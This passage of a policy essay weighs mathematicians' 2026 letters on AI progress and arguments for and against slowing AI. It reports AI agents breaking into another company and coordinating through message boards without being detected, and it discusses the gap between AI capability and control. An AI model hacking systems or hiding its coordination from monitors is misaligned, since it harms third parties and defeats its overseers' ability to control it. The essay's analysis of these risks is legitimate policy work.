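The medallists object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In their view, solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea, and other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying that idea until it could go into a textbook. An AI company can produce the solution without the rest of this process. The medallists fear that companies producing such solutions in bulk "could destroy fertile ground instead of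 breathing life into new ideas". They add that rushed announcements leave out earlier work by other people, which raises questions of plagiarism. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25, compared an AI solution to being dropped by air on the summit of Mount Everest instead of climbing it.

The declaration ends with an appeal to mathematicians, AI companies and society to address these issues urgently, but proposes no specific measure. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Leiden had just over 3,000 signatures after its first eight weeks. The medallists' fame and the Navier–Stokes news probably both contributed to the difference, so it is weak evidence that mathematicians prefer one text to the other.

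Forty-two mathematicians, all Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society, sent a letter to its president, Paul Nurse, on 16 September. They warned of AI's danger to humanity and discussed mathematics mainly as evidence of it. They wrote that models now work at the level of top human mathematicians in many areas of mathematics and are probably about as strong in other technical fields, including cybersecurity and the development of biological agents. According to Times Higher Education, they called the situation "an emergency" and asked the Society to "use its influence to convey this view to government and the media". Other mathematicians could add their support through a companion page, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the Society has replied.

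Even in this letter, which expresses the most alarm of the four, the signatories ask for publicity, not a pause. A Fellow who signed it may well favour a pause, but the signature alone does not show that.

| Text | Who could sign | Signatures | Stated reason | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | Anyone | Over 30,000 by September 2023 | Companies are racing to build systems that nobody can reliably control | Laboratories stop training models above GPT-4 for at least six months | No pause |
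| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | AI scientists, executives and other public figures | Over 350 at launch | AI could cause human extinction | Treat this risk as a global priority | Heads of leading AI companies signed; no measure to carry out |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Anyone | Over 50,000 | People could lose work, freedom or their lives | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | No ban |
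| Leiden Declaration, 2 June 2026 | Open to the public | Over 3,000 by late July | AI threatens the values of mathematical research | Disclose AI use, credit people, keep peer review, regulate companies | Endorsed by the International Mathematical Union and Nature |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,134 at launch; Willison later gives 1,324 | AI may soon automate AI research, with unpredictable effects on speed | US support for international tools to pace development | Endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic |
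| Fields medallists' declaration, 11 September 2026 | 25 medallists, then anyone | Over 7,200 by 16 September | Mass-produced proofs can harm understanding | Mathematicians, companies and society address the problem urgently | Wide support in mathematics, and several published dissents |
| Fellows' letter, 16 September 2026 | 42 Fellows and Foreign Members without significant ties to AI companies; other mathematicians in support | Almost 200, according to Times Higher Education | AI is advancing very fast in mathematics and probably elsewhere | The Royal Society tells government and the media that this is an emergency | Unclear whether the Society has replied |

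The signature counts are hard to compare because the pools of possible signers differ so much in size. Forty-two Fellows are a large group within one section of a small academy, while 30,000 people are a tiny fraction of those who could have signed an open letter online.

"Too fast" also has different meanings in these texts. The medallists object to how quickly companies publish solutions. A company could meet that objection by spending a year on each proof, writing it up properly and crediting earlier work, while training new models faster than ever. A pause in training would do little for the medallists, because existing models could continue to produce proofs. The Fellows and the company staff are worried about how quickly the models themselves improve, which slower and more careful publishing would not address.

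The Leiden authors and the Fellows nearly contradict each other on one point. The Leiden authors complain that companies misleadingly use mathematical tasks to measure a model's general reasoning. The Fellows infer from the models' success in mathematics that they are probably strong in other technical fields. New results came out in the four months between the two texts, but better results in mathematics do not by themselves show that the skill carries over. The Fellows need evidence from those other fields to make their inference convincing.

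### Why the Fellows stressed their independence

The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states near its beginning that none of its signatories has "any significant involvement with AI companies". When Green introduced the letter, he said this matters because people often ask whether warnings about AI are just hype from the companies or an attempt to protect the companies' interests. He argued that mathematicians can see the speed of development for themselves.

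An executive's warning that his product may soon be dangerously powerful is hard to interpret because it also advertises the product's power to investors. A Fellow with no stake in an AI company gains nothing from making its models look powerful. Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026) also accuses the companies of using stories about dangerous AI to shift blame from themselves to their tools. When OpenAI's agents hacked into the company Hugging Face, the article argues, OpenAI presented the break-in as a frightening sign of the agents' abilities, although it had switched off safeguards and failed to use routine monitoring.

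The rule kept Tao from signing the letter, although he is a corresponding Fellow and supports it, because he has worked with the AI industry on various projects. In late May 2026 he had appeared in an OpenAI video about the value of its products for research. Harris praised Tao's generosity but called it unhealthy to treat him as the voice of mathematics. By September Tao was describing an industry "increasingly focused on the race to develop extremely powerful, autonomous AI technologies", in a comment quoted in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026). Two days after that comment he was one of the 25 medallists, whose declaration did not bar people who had worked with the industry. Bumiller's later interview, *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, reports that Tao was doing very little mathematics of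 his own.

Tao's change of mind is useful evidence because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had access to the industry. Excluding people like him made the Fellows' letter harder to dismiss but left out informed witnesses. "Pacing the Frontier" did the opposite and allowed only company employees to sign. Those employees can see unreleased models but have money at stake, while the Fellows have no commercial interest but must judge largely from what companies publish. Both groups are concerned about speed, which is better evidence than either letter alone because a wish to promote AI products cannot explain both. The two letters are not wholly independent, though. The Fellows mention warnings by former company employees and say the progress they have seen in mathematics persuades them to take those warnings seriously.

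### Whether mathematicians are defending their own trade

The Fellows' rule does not remove every personal interest, because AI may take away much of mathematicians' work and prestige whether or not they own shares in an AI company. The Economist asked whether they were "talking their own book out of fear", or arguing for their own benefit, in an article that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. It compared the medallists with Socrates, who complained that writing would weaken people's memory, and with people who worried about ballpoint pens and electronic calculators. Such fears have usually proved unfounded, and The Economist found it hard to argue that humanity is worse off for knowing more. But it conceded that tools change how people think, and warned that a mental skill can waste away when people rely on a tool to remember something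 for them, which psychologists call "cognitive offloading".

That concession helps the medallists more than the calculator comparison hurts them. Calculators replaced arithmetic, which most mathematicians considered a chore, whereas the new systems replace the attempt to solve a problem, which the medallists say is how students learn to do research. Self-interest may explain why the medallists noticed the danger first, but it isn't evidence for or against the danger.

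Gowers has considered the same conflict of interest in his own case. He wrote in July that solving a hard problem after months of work is extremely satisfying, and that he would be sad to lose a way of life that had sustained him for forty years. But he distrusted this as an argument, because it would mean doing mathematics the slow way for the pleasure of a tiny fraction of the world's population.

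Gowers was more worried that the community's knowledge would disappear. He imagined a pandemic that killed every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but people would need decades to learn how to use them again. AI could have a similar effect if young people saw no reason to spend years becoming experts. To prevent this, he would change what the profession rewards. If one person gets an AI system to solve a famous problem with a single request, and another works out what the solution means and explains it to others, the second should receive most of the credit. He admitted that AI might eventually write better explanations too.

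In September Gowers also declined to sign the medallists' declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he accepted that mathematics is in crisis but rejected the claim that understanding is its primary goal. Although some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, a large part of the profession, including Gowers, mainly wants to solve problems and values understanding because it helps them do so. He did not want to tell these mathematicians that their temperament was wrong. He also disclosed that OpenAI has given him free early access to its models but has never paid him, hoping that readers would not dismiss his argument because of these links.

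Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, went further, writing for Proofs and Prompts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He pointed out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. If a famous problem turns out to be easy for a machine, he would count that as a discovery. Nguyen has a commercial interest of his own, but his example is fair. It is less persuasive for a proof like Alpöge's, which no human fully understood as of early December. The work on finite simple groups was spread among many people, but each part had human authors who could explain it.

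M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, criticised the declaration from the opposite side. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but universities and journals have rewarded people for the number of papers they publish, and he thought it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being good at it. In his view, 25 Fields medallists wasted a chance to use their authority to demand reform. The criticism is strong because the declaration makes no specific proposal. The Leiden text, which was prepared over eight months instead of a week, has a long list of them.

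The economist Tyler Cowen questioned whether such appeals can work. The medallists wrote that the effect of AI on mathematics will depend largely on decisions by the people who control the technology. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, Cowen (2026) says they give "no actual argument" for this. He finds it disturbing that fewer economists may carry the ideas of their field in their heads, but he expects enormous benefits for economics, most of which economists cannot yet foresee. If he is right that company leaders have little control over the outcome, a letter that appeals to their judgement will achieve little. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to pause some of its internal runs shows that a company can change its own pace, at least for a while, but not that the rest of the industry would follow.

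## The case for slowing AI because its progress is nonlinear and poorly understood

The Royal Society Fellows' September letter contains most of an argument for slowing AI, though it does not ask anyone to do so. Other scientists have openly called for a slowdown. In November the British mathematician Ian Stewart said one was needed to gain time to weigh AI's benefits and risks and set sensible rules, according to Europa Press' *El matemático Ian Stewart defiende una "desaceleración" de la IA* (2026). He doubted that it would happen unless investors stepped back.

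### The argument step by step

Combined with what these other scientists have said, the Fellows' reasoning runs like this:

1. AI systems have quickly reached the level of the top human mathematicians in many parts of mathematics. (Observation)
2. There is a significant chance that they will develop superhuman abilities within a similarly short time. (Inference)
3. They are probably about as strong in other technical fields, such as cybersecurity, the control of autonomous weapons, the development of biological and chemical agents, and targeted misinformation. (Inference)
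4. Their abilities in those fields will grow about as fast. (Inference)
5. Nobody understands these systems, or where further progress leads, well enough to say when they will become dangerous. (Observation about what experts know)
6. By the time the danger is obvious to the public, it may be too late to act. (Inference)
7. Developers should therefore slow down before the danger is obvious. (Conclusion)

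The letter, as Times Higher Education quotes it, makes every part of this argument except the claim that AI progress is poorly understood and the conclusion that it should be slowed. The Fellows call comparable strength in other fields "highly likely", but introduce both claims about future speed with "we must assume". That phrase is closer to advice to plan for such speed than to a forecast of it.

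The opening observation is well supported. Only three years before its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI described its models as good at grade-school mathematics, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Matt Baker complained that something massive happened every time he was ready to write about the subject. One week it was a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and the next it was Navier–Stokes.

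Terence Tao said in a lecture that AI companies keep accelerating with no idea of what will follow, and that they have no reason to go so fast (Jay, 2026, *不er，咋陶哲轩也成AI减速派了？？*). Geoffrey Hinton considers the risk of losing control of AI significant and says that experts are guessing at the odds (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman proposed mathematics as a way to understand AI's theoretical foundations (Tsimerman, 2026, *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*).

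Even leading mathematicians have misjudged the pace of AI progress. Jay writes that Cédric Villani, another Fields medallist, dismissed language models as statistical parrots only three months before he compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result to the end of the world. His surprise shows that his forecast was bad, but it doesn't show that progress had accelerated.

If nobody understands how AI progresses, nobody can be confident that it will advance as fast in biology as it did in mathematics, which also weakens part of the case for slowing it. The Fellows can answer that they need only a significant chance of such rapid progress. How much slowing that chance justifies depends on how bad the harm would be and whether people could undo it.

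### From mathematics to other fields

The inference from AI's progress in mathematics to its progress in other technical fields is the easiest part of the argument to dispute. The Korea Times argues that AI has done so well in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because these fields offer plenty of training data, quick feedback and clear right and wrong answers. AI is weaker where results are slow or messy, as in the search for a cancer cure. On this view, mathematics is an unusually favourable case for AI. The Leiden authors made a similar complaint about using mathematics to measure general reasoning.

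The objection applies less to cybersecurity than to some other fields on the Fellows' list. An attempted break-in succeeds or fails almost at once, so a model can learn from its mistakes about as quickly as it can with a proof checker. There is also direct evidence that models are strong in cybersecurity. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its abilities in this field, and The Straits Times reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face coordinated undetected through message boards.

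Biological and chemical agents are a harder case for the Fellows. A laboratory experiment can take days or weeks, and a failed one may not show what went wrong. Misinformation falls in between, because a model's operators can count clicks within minutes but may need months to find out whether anyone changed their mind.

The Fellows' argument does not depend on every field behaving like mathematics, since rapid progress in one dangerous field would be reason enough for concern. Cybersecurity is probably such a field, but evidence that AI is good at hacking is not yet evidence that humanity could die out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against treating exceptional performance on a cognitive task as proof of a complete path to extinction. AI would also have to cause large effects in the real world, those effects would have to spread, and attempts to stop them and recover from them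 would have to fail. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, and proofs in mathematics provide little for any of them.

### Institutions that adapt at their own speed

Whether people would act too late depends partly on how long their institutions take to respond. Suppose a government takes two years to put a rule into effect, and starts when AI's capability is 25 on the invented scale used earlier. If AI gains 5 points a year, the rule takes effect at 35. If capability doubles every year, the rule takes effect at 100, and if it doubles every six months, at 400. A rule written for a system at 25 might still suit one at 35 but is unlikely to suit one at 400. In general, with a delay of *L* years and a doubling time of *T* years, capability multiplies by 2^(*L*/*T*) before the rule takes effect.

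Mathematicians experienced this on a small scale in the autumn. In late October, six or seven weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the Royal Society held a hastily arranged meeting about AI's effect on their field. More than 300 people attended in person and 700 online, according to *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), in which the Greek news site Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος summarises a Guardian report. By then OpenAI had also published its 722 manuscripts, which claim to settle 377 open questions, according to Mint. Jon Keating of Oxford, who helped organise the meeting, said mathematicians felt almost surrounded.

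Speed can also undermine mathematicians' long-standing custom of telling one another about promising ideas before finishing them. This is fairly safe if rivals need months to exploit an idea. In a passage that Willison quotes, Tao warns that even a rumour about someone's project can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping their best ideas secret, which he says would reverse centuries of open science.

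The Bulwark applies the same reasoning to jobs. It argues that complex systems, such as ecosystems and economies, can absorb large changes that come slowly but may collapse under a sudden shock. In its view, job losses over five or ten years would be worrying, but the same losses spread over twenty years would not, because new industries would have time to grow.

The speed of job losses affects how many workers remain unemployed. Suppose AI eliminates 10% of jobs and the economy can create new jobs for 1% of the workforce each year. If this takes twenty years, AI displaces 0.5% of the workforce a year and everyone finds new work. If it takes five years, AI displaces 2% a year, and 5% of the workforce is still unemployed at the end. The Bulwark adds that unemployed workers spend less, which can cost other people their jobs, so unemployment could be even higher.

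Speed may also affect how companies use AI. Mint distinguishes between firms that replace employees with AI and firms that redesign work so that employees can do more. Replacement brings in revenue sooner, while redesign takes more time and thought but preserves jobs. AI companies that have spent heavily on computing are under pressure to show revenue quickly, which favours replacement. The same article says mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly, so the shock to employment may arrive much more slowly than frontier models improve.

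The assumption that institutions adapt at a fixed speed is too strong. Volunteers could certify the Riemann proof within a day because they already had the tools to check it. An opponent could conclude that governments should prepare better instead of slowing AI. Supporters of slowing can reply that the tools took far longer than a day to build, and that most institutions have no comparable tools ready.

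Stewart told Europa Press that regulation comes late because governments tend to pay more attention to a new technology's promised benefits than to its risks, and by the time the dangers are evident the companies have grown too large. If he is right, a slowdown will not by itself make lawmakers act earlier, because the evidence they wait for will also arrive later. But if the first serious harm made them act, slower progress would give them more time before a worse one.

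### A gap that widens without an explosion

None of this requires an intelligence explosion, because the gap between AI's capability and people's capacity to control it can widen at steady rates. In the notation of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the gap is *G* = *C*_AI − *C*_control, and if

d*C*_AI/d*t* > d*C*_control/d*t*, then d*G*/d*t* > 0.

The paper cautions that there is no agreed scale for measuring either quantity, so the subtraction is more a way of organising the question than a calculation anyone can carry out. It adds that a widening gap need not mean control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may still have a comfortable margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

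The time left to act depends on the missing danger line, the gap between AI and control at which safeguards fail. In an invented example with the same rates as before, AI gains 5 points a year, control gains 3, and the gap today is 10. If safeguards fail at a gap of 30, people have ten years. If they fail at 100, people have forty-five years. If they fail at 5, it is already too late for a slowdown alone to restore safety.

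The example is also a good argument for modest measures. Cutting AI's gain by a fifth, from 5 points a year to 4, halves the growth of the gap and doubles the remaining time from ten years to twenty. Raising control's gain from 3 to 4 has the same effect, so someone who dislikes slowdowns can accept the argument and propose spending more on safety research instead. That would fail if safety research cannot use more money quickly, or if the researchers who do it also help companies build stronger models.

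It is hard to establish whether control is growing more slowly. According to The Straits Times, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that people find AI increasingly difficult to understand and control, and that he feared "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He has better information than most people, and the unnoticed coordination among OpenAI's agents supports his view. But one monitoring failure is not enough to show whether monitoring is getting better or worse relative to the models.

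### What waiting is worth

Trial and error is often reasonable when people can reverse their mistakes. But waiting may be valuable if a mistake would be irreversible, even when the technology will probably turn out well, because it keeps open the choice not to proceed. Economists call this option value.

The MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo model this choice in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). In their model, people learn about a technology in two ways. They learn by doing when they develop or deploy it on a larger scale and observe the effects, and they learn by waiting when evidence arrives over time without any increase in scale. Learning by doing is risky because nobody in the model can reduce the scale again. Learning by waiting delays any benefits, which matters because people are impatient.

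A small example, with numbers that are not from the paper, illustrates the trade-off. A technology starts at level 0 and can rise as high as level 10, but its level cannot fall. Each level brings 1 point of benefit a year if the technology is good and 3 points of harm a year if it is bad. There is an 80% chance that it is good. The example lasts two years, and society values a point next year at 0.9 of a point now.

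Suppose first that everyone will know after a year whether the technology is good, whatever they do in the meantime. Going straight to level 10 brings an expected 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points a year, or 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 in total. If the technology turns out to be bad, society can't go back. Staying at 0 brings nothing in the first year. In the second year, society goes to 10 only if the technology is good, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. Waiting is worth almost twice as much, even though the technology is probably good.

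Now suppose that people learn the truth only by using the technology at level 2 or above. After a year at level 0 they know nothing new, so their best choice is to go to 10 blindly, for 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points. A small first step to level 2 is much better. It brings an expected 0.4 points in the first year. Going to 10 in the second year if the news is good adds an expected 7.2, and being stuck at level 2 if the news is bad subtracts about 1.1.

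| Plan for the first year | Truth emerges with time alone | Truth emerges only through use |
|---|---|---|
| Go to level 10 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Go to level 2, then decide | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Stay at level 0, then decide | 7.2 | 1.8 |

A complete halt is the best plan in one column and the worst in the other. The small step does well in both, so it is the natural choice for someone who doesn't know which kind of learning matters more. The value of going slowly also depends on whether a harmful technology can be switched off. If society could do that after the first year, going straight to 10 would be worth 9.2 points, more than either other plan.

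Impatience makes less difference here, since going straight to 10 would become the best plan only if society valued next year's benefits at less than a third of this year's. Confidence matters more, because going straight to 10 would be best in both columns if the chance that the technology is good rose from 80% to above about 85%.

A company may choose differently from society even if it has the same information. Suppose it receives all the benefits but bears only a third of the harm. It then expects 11.4 points from going straight to 10 and about 8 from the small step, so it rushes. Koh and Sanguanmoo want regulation to solve this problem through an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. If people learn only through use, the cap in this example would be 2 in the first year. In the second year, it would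 rise to 10 after good news and stay at 2 after bad news.

They prove that such a limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately learns and however much it favours risk. Intuitively, a company that favours risk will go slower than the limit only if it has a good reason, and caution then benefits society too. If the number of technology levels is finite, the limit is also the only such policy that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The proofs assume that the regulator can see the level a company has reached and enforce the limit.

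The model can also include the time that institutions need. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a dangerous technology can become safe as people develop laws or technical protections, and that this is harder at a larger scale. If a year's work at level 0 has a 50% chance of making the bad version safe, then waiting is worth 8.1 points instead of 7.2 in the case where time reveals the truth.

Some steps in AI development are harder to reverse than others. A company can delete a model it has trained but not released. Once it publishes the model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies other people have made. The Bulwark writes that society cannot exactly unlearn a technology but can still regulate its use. Option value is therefore a stronger reason to delay an open-weight release than to delay a training run, unless the system could cause serious harm or escape control inside the company.

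The model also explains why people who fear extinction can favor caution even when they are very unsure of the odds. Times Higher Education reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade at 10%. If Hinton is right, this is a guess. But if the harm at each level were a hundred times the benefit, going straight to 10 would be the best plan only when the chance of a bad technology was below about 0.5%. Coxon's figure could then be nearly twenty times too high without changing the decision. However, people could use the same arithmetic to block almost any invention for which someone can imagine a catastrophe.

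### When to slow down, and for how long

Opponents can argue that if nobody knows how AI progress will unfold, nobody knows when to slow it. A pause might end before the danger arrives, or hold back harmless systems for years. Similar warnings have been premature before. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1872 that he feared "none of the existing machines" but the speed at which they were changing, and argued for destroying the more advanced ones. The two economists reject his pessimism and say that people do not know whether such machines would be harmful.

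They also think, in hindsight, that the 2023 pause letter was premature. They write that more powerful AI systems have since "not caused significant harm" and that continued scaling has taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. This is a serious objection to the letter. Its signatories wanted confidence in a system's effects before anyone developed it, but some of the confidence people now have came from developing stronger systems.

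Supporters of slowing can partly answer this by saying that a decision can be right even if the danger does not materialise. In the example where time reveals the truth, waiting is the best plan, even though four times out of five the year will look wasted afterwards. Evidence from weaker models is also a limited guide to stronger ones, and Koh and Sanguanmoo note that some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed. Their paper dates from June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although people may disagree about whether that attack counts as significant harm. Still, each new generation of models that causes little harm should make supporters somewhat less worried about the next, and an argument for slowing would be weak if such evidence never changed it.

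Supporters can tie a slowdown to a condition instead of a date, as Pachocki does with shared safety standards. This avoids guessing how many months are enough, but somebody must decide what the standards require. If the condition were a full understanding of how AI systems work, a slowdown might never end. A narrower condition, such as reliably detecting when agents coordinate in secret, would be easier to test and could be met sooner.

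An adaptive speed limit does not need an end date, because the regulator loosens or tightens it as evidence arrives. But Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them. They suggest the world may still be some distance from needing such a policy.

Whether poor understanding of AI justifies a pause or only a slowdown depends on what people could learn in the meantime. Mathematicians such as Tsimerman could study how existing models work without anyone training a larger one. If the most important discoveries can be made this way, a halt to training would prevent people from learning little of importance. But other dangers may appear only when companies run more capable systems on a larger scale, and a halt would then delay both the dangers and the evidence of them. A slowdown, with small increases and time to study each one,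 is a better response to that possibility.

Delay also does more harm in some fields than in others. Tao urged AI companies to stop solving mathematical problems so quickly because no emergency requires it, and Jay observes that solving a famous conjecture rarely has a direct practical use. Stewart sees clear benefits and no obvious dangers in using AI to work out how proteins fold. Slowing the training of general-purpose models could delay both kinds of work, but a year's delay matters far more to a patient waiting for a treatment than to a mathematician waiting for a proof.

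## The case against slowing because it keeps powerful tools from the many

Some opponents of a slowdown object that it would deprive people of AI's benefits. They make three arguments, which are easy to confuse. The access argument is that limits leave the strongest tools with a few companies and governments. The power argument is that whoever decides who may build AI gains control over everyone else. The delay argument is that cures, tutoring and expert help would arrive later, and that the poor would lose most.

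The argument that slowing AI concentrates power and the argument that it delays cures apply to different measures. If every country stopped training larger models for a year, no company would pull ahead of the public, but some cures might come later. If a government banned only open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change, companies could still use their own models to look for cures, but they would keep the strongest tools to themselves.

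### Access to the full model

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made the access argument early. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to proposals to license AI models and set safety standards for developing them. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safety can therefore, he said, only keep people away from the model itself and offer them a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The company's staff would still have the full model, which they could study, modify and use to build better ones. Rich organisations would train their own, at a cost he put at about $100 million, and unscrupulous ones would steal a copy, leaving everyone else with only the restricted service.

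Howard wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI, for example in medicine. He concluded that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model only calculates numbers until someone connects it to something. But a model can cause harm while its developer is running it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A follow-up essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), handles such cases better. It distinguishes release, which means giving others a model's parameters and code, from deployment, which means running a system that uses them. It counts a company's internal use as deployment, so a law on deployment could cover the company's own experiments.

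Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made the access argument in a July 2026 interview. He said that developing AI in the controlled way his rivals wanted would be like "abandoning our values", according to Gupta in *Mark Zuckerberg slams OpenAI- Anthropic over 'centralisation' of AI power*. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir led a petition asking US lawmakers not to impose "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Anthropic refused to sign. Amodei replied that he did not want to ban such models, but that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo safety testing.

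Zuckerberg makes this case most fully in *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay dated 10 August 2026. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford better help. He applies the same reasoning to business and cybersecurity, and promises free versions of Meta's AI for billions of people.

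Zuckerberg promises most people a service, the kind of access Howard thought inadequate. Users who want more computing power would bid for it in an auction, so the richer side in a lawsuit could still buy better legal help. Only open-weight models give people what Howard meant by full access. Griffin and Wagner report in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that Meta announced an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, the day the essay came out and intends to publish the parameters of a version of its stronger Muse Spark.

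Access is a strong argument against limits on release, but it can support limits on training. Suppose a company uses each new model for six months before the public gets it, and capability doubles every year. The company's best model is then about 1.4 times as capable as the public's. If a regulator makes the company wait a year before release, the ratio rises to 2. If the wait stays at six months but progress slows to one doubling every two years, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Slower training therefore narrows the gap between insiders and everyone else, provided the companies obey the limit.

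### Who decides who may build

Howard warned that licensing would give a board the final say over who could build the best models, making it "potentially the most powerful group in the world". The adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose would need a regulator with similar authority. Companies could gain power too. According to *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they could use a licensing regime to dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders.

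Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from the people who control it. The policy institute Chatham House has published a similar argument that concentrated power is a fundamental risk of AI and that only wider access can reduce it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that a pause could concentrate power by accident. If it exempted national security, AI work would move from civilian companies to the military, where the public can see less of it. Governments might also build a strong system of control to enforce the pause, then keep that system in place.

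Zuckerberg argues that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people's interests conflict. He would prefer many competing systems that serve different people and check one another. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

The obvious reply is that without a licensing board, the companies hold the power. They decide what to build and who may use it, and voters cannot remove their executives. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a critical essay, says Zuckerberg presents a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could require independent audits, make companies pay for the harm their products cause, or fund public research, all without giving one body the sole right to decide who builds AI.

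Zuckerberg himself accepts some central control. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. He thinks a similar arrangement across the industry would help. A body that did this for every company would have much of the power Howard feared, although companies might be free to leave it. Zuckerberg also wants laboratories to give the government versions of new models that are still in training. Officials would then have stronger tools than the public, at least for a while.

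Zuckerberg writes that a self-improving AI system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of power. To keep people in control, he wants the companies to devote most of their computing capacity to people's own goals. But a system that had 1% of the world's capacity and used it 100 times as efficiently would do slightly more work than the other 99%. Devoting most of the hardware to people's goals would not protect the balance of power unless the gain in efficiency also spread to everyone else. Zuckerberg recognises that such a system could dominate, so his remedy depends on laboratories making similar advances at about the same time.

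### Letting each company set its own pace

In September, after Amodei called on the industry to slow down together, Zuckerberg said that each company should set its own pace. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places him close to Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Zuckerberg was more cautious. According to WOWO's *Zuckerberg says AI companies should set their own pace on safety*, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to deal with safety and security problems, without asking competitors to stop.

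Zuckerberg expects customers and courts to keep companies careful. People will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, which gives laboratories a "strong natural incentive" to fix them (quoted in Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). Companies are also liable for harm. Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* reports that he also wants more independent evaluators.

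These incentives work best when the customer is the person harmed. An agent that breaks into someone else's network at its owner's request is doing what the customer wants. Liability helps the victim in that case, but only after the attack and only up to what the company can pay. The incentives also did not prevent one of Meta's own models from hacking another company days before Zuckerberg's August essay, an attack reported by Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

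The Muse delay also shows that Zuckerberg does not think people should get every tool as soon as it exists. In August he wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger US leadership in AI, but in September he cited a delay of several months as good practice. He therefore objects less to delay than to letting anyone outside the company order it.

### What wide access assumes

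The access and power arguments depend on tools spreading widely if governments do not interfere. They may not, because companies can have their own reasons to hold models back, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Griffin and Wagner report that Meta spent much of the preceding year working on proprietary models it could charge for.

They also assume that ordinary people can defend themselves with the tools they get. Howard argues that most people are not malicious, so if everyone had powerful AI, defenders would far outnumber attackers. He pointed to open-source software, where many people look for weaknesses and share fixes. Zuckerberg adds that companies dealing with incidents such as the Hugging Face attack have used open models to fix vulnerabilities.

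This is a good argument about software, because a programmer can write a fix once and send it to everyone. For weapons that one person could use to kill millions, the ratio of defenders to attackers matters less than the number of attackers. If a billion people have a tool and one in ten million would use it for mass murder, that is a hundred people. Defence against a new disease also takes longer than a software update, since people must make a vaccine and deliver it.

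Howard and Zuckerberg both see the problem and would restrict materials and equipment instead of knowledge. Howard suggested securing laboratories and the machines that print DNA, which he thought would be a far smaller job than restricting the world's computers. Zuckerberg wants tighter control of harmful materials and faster approval of treatments. The case for wide access would be much stronger if these measures were in place before the models that make them necessary.

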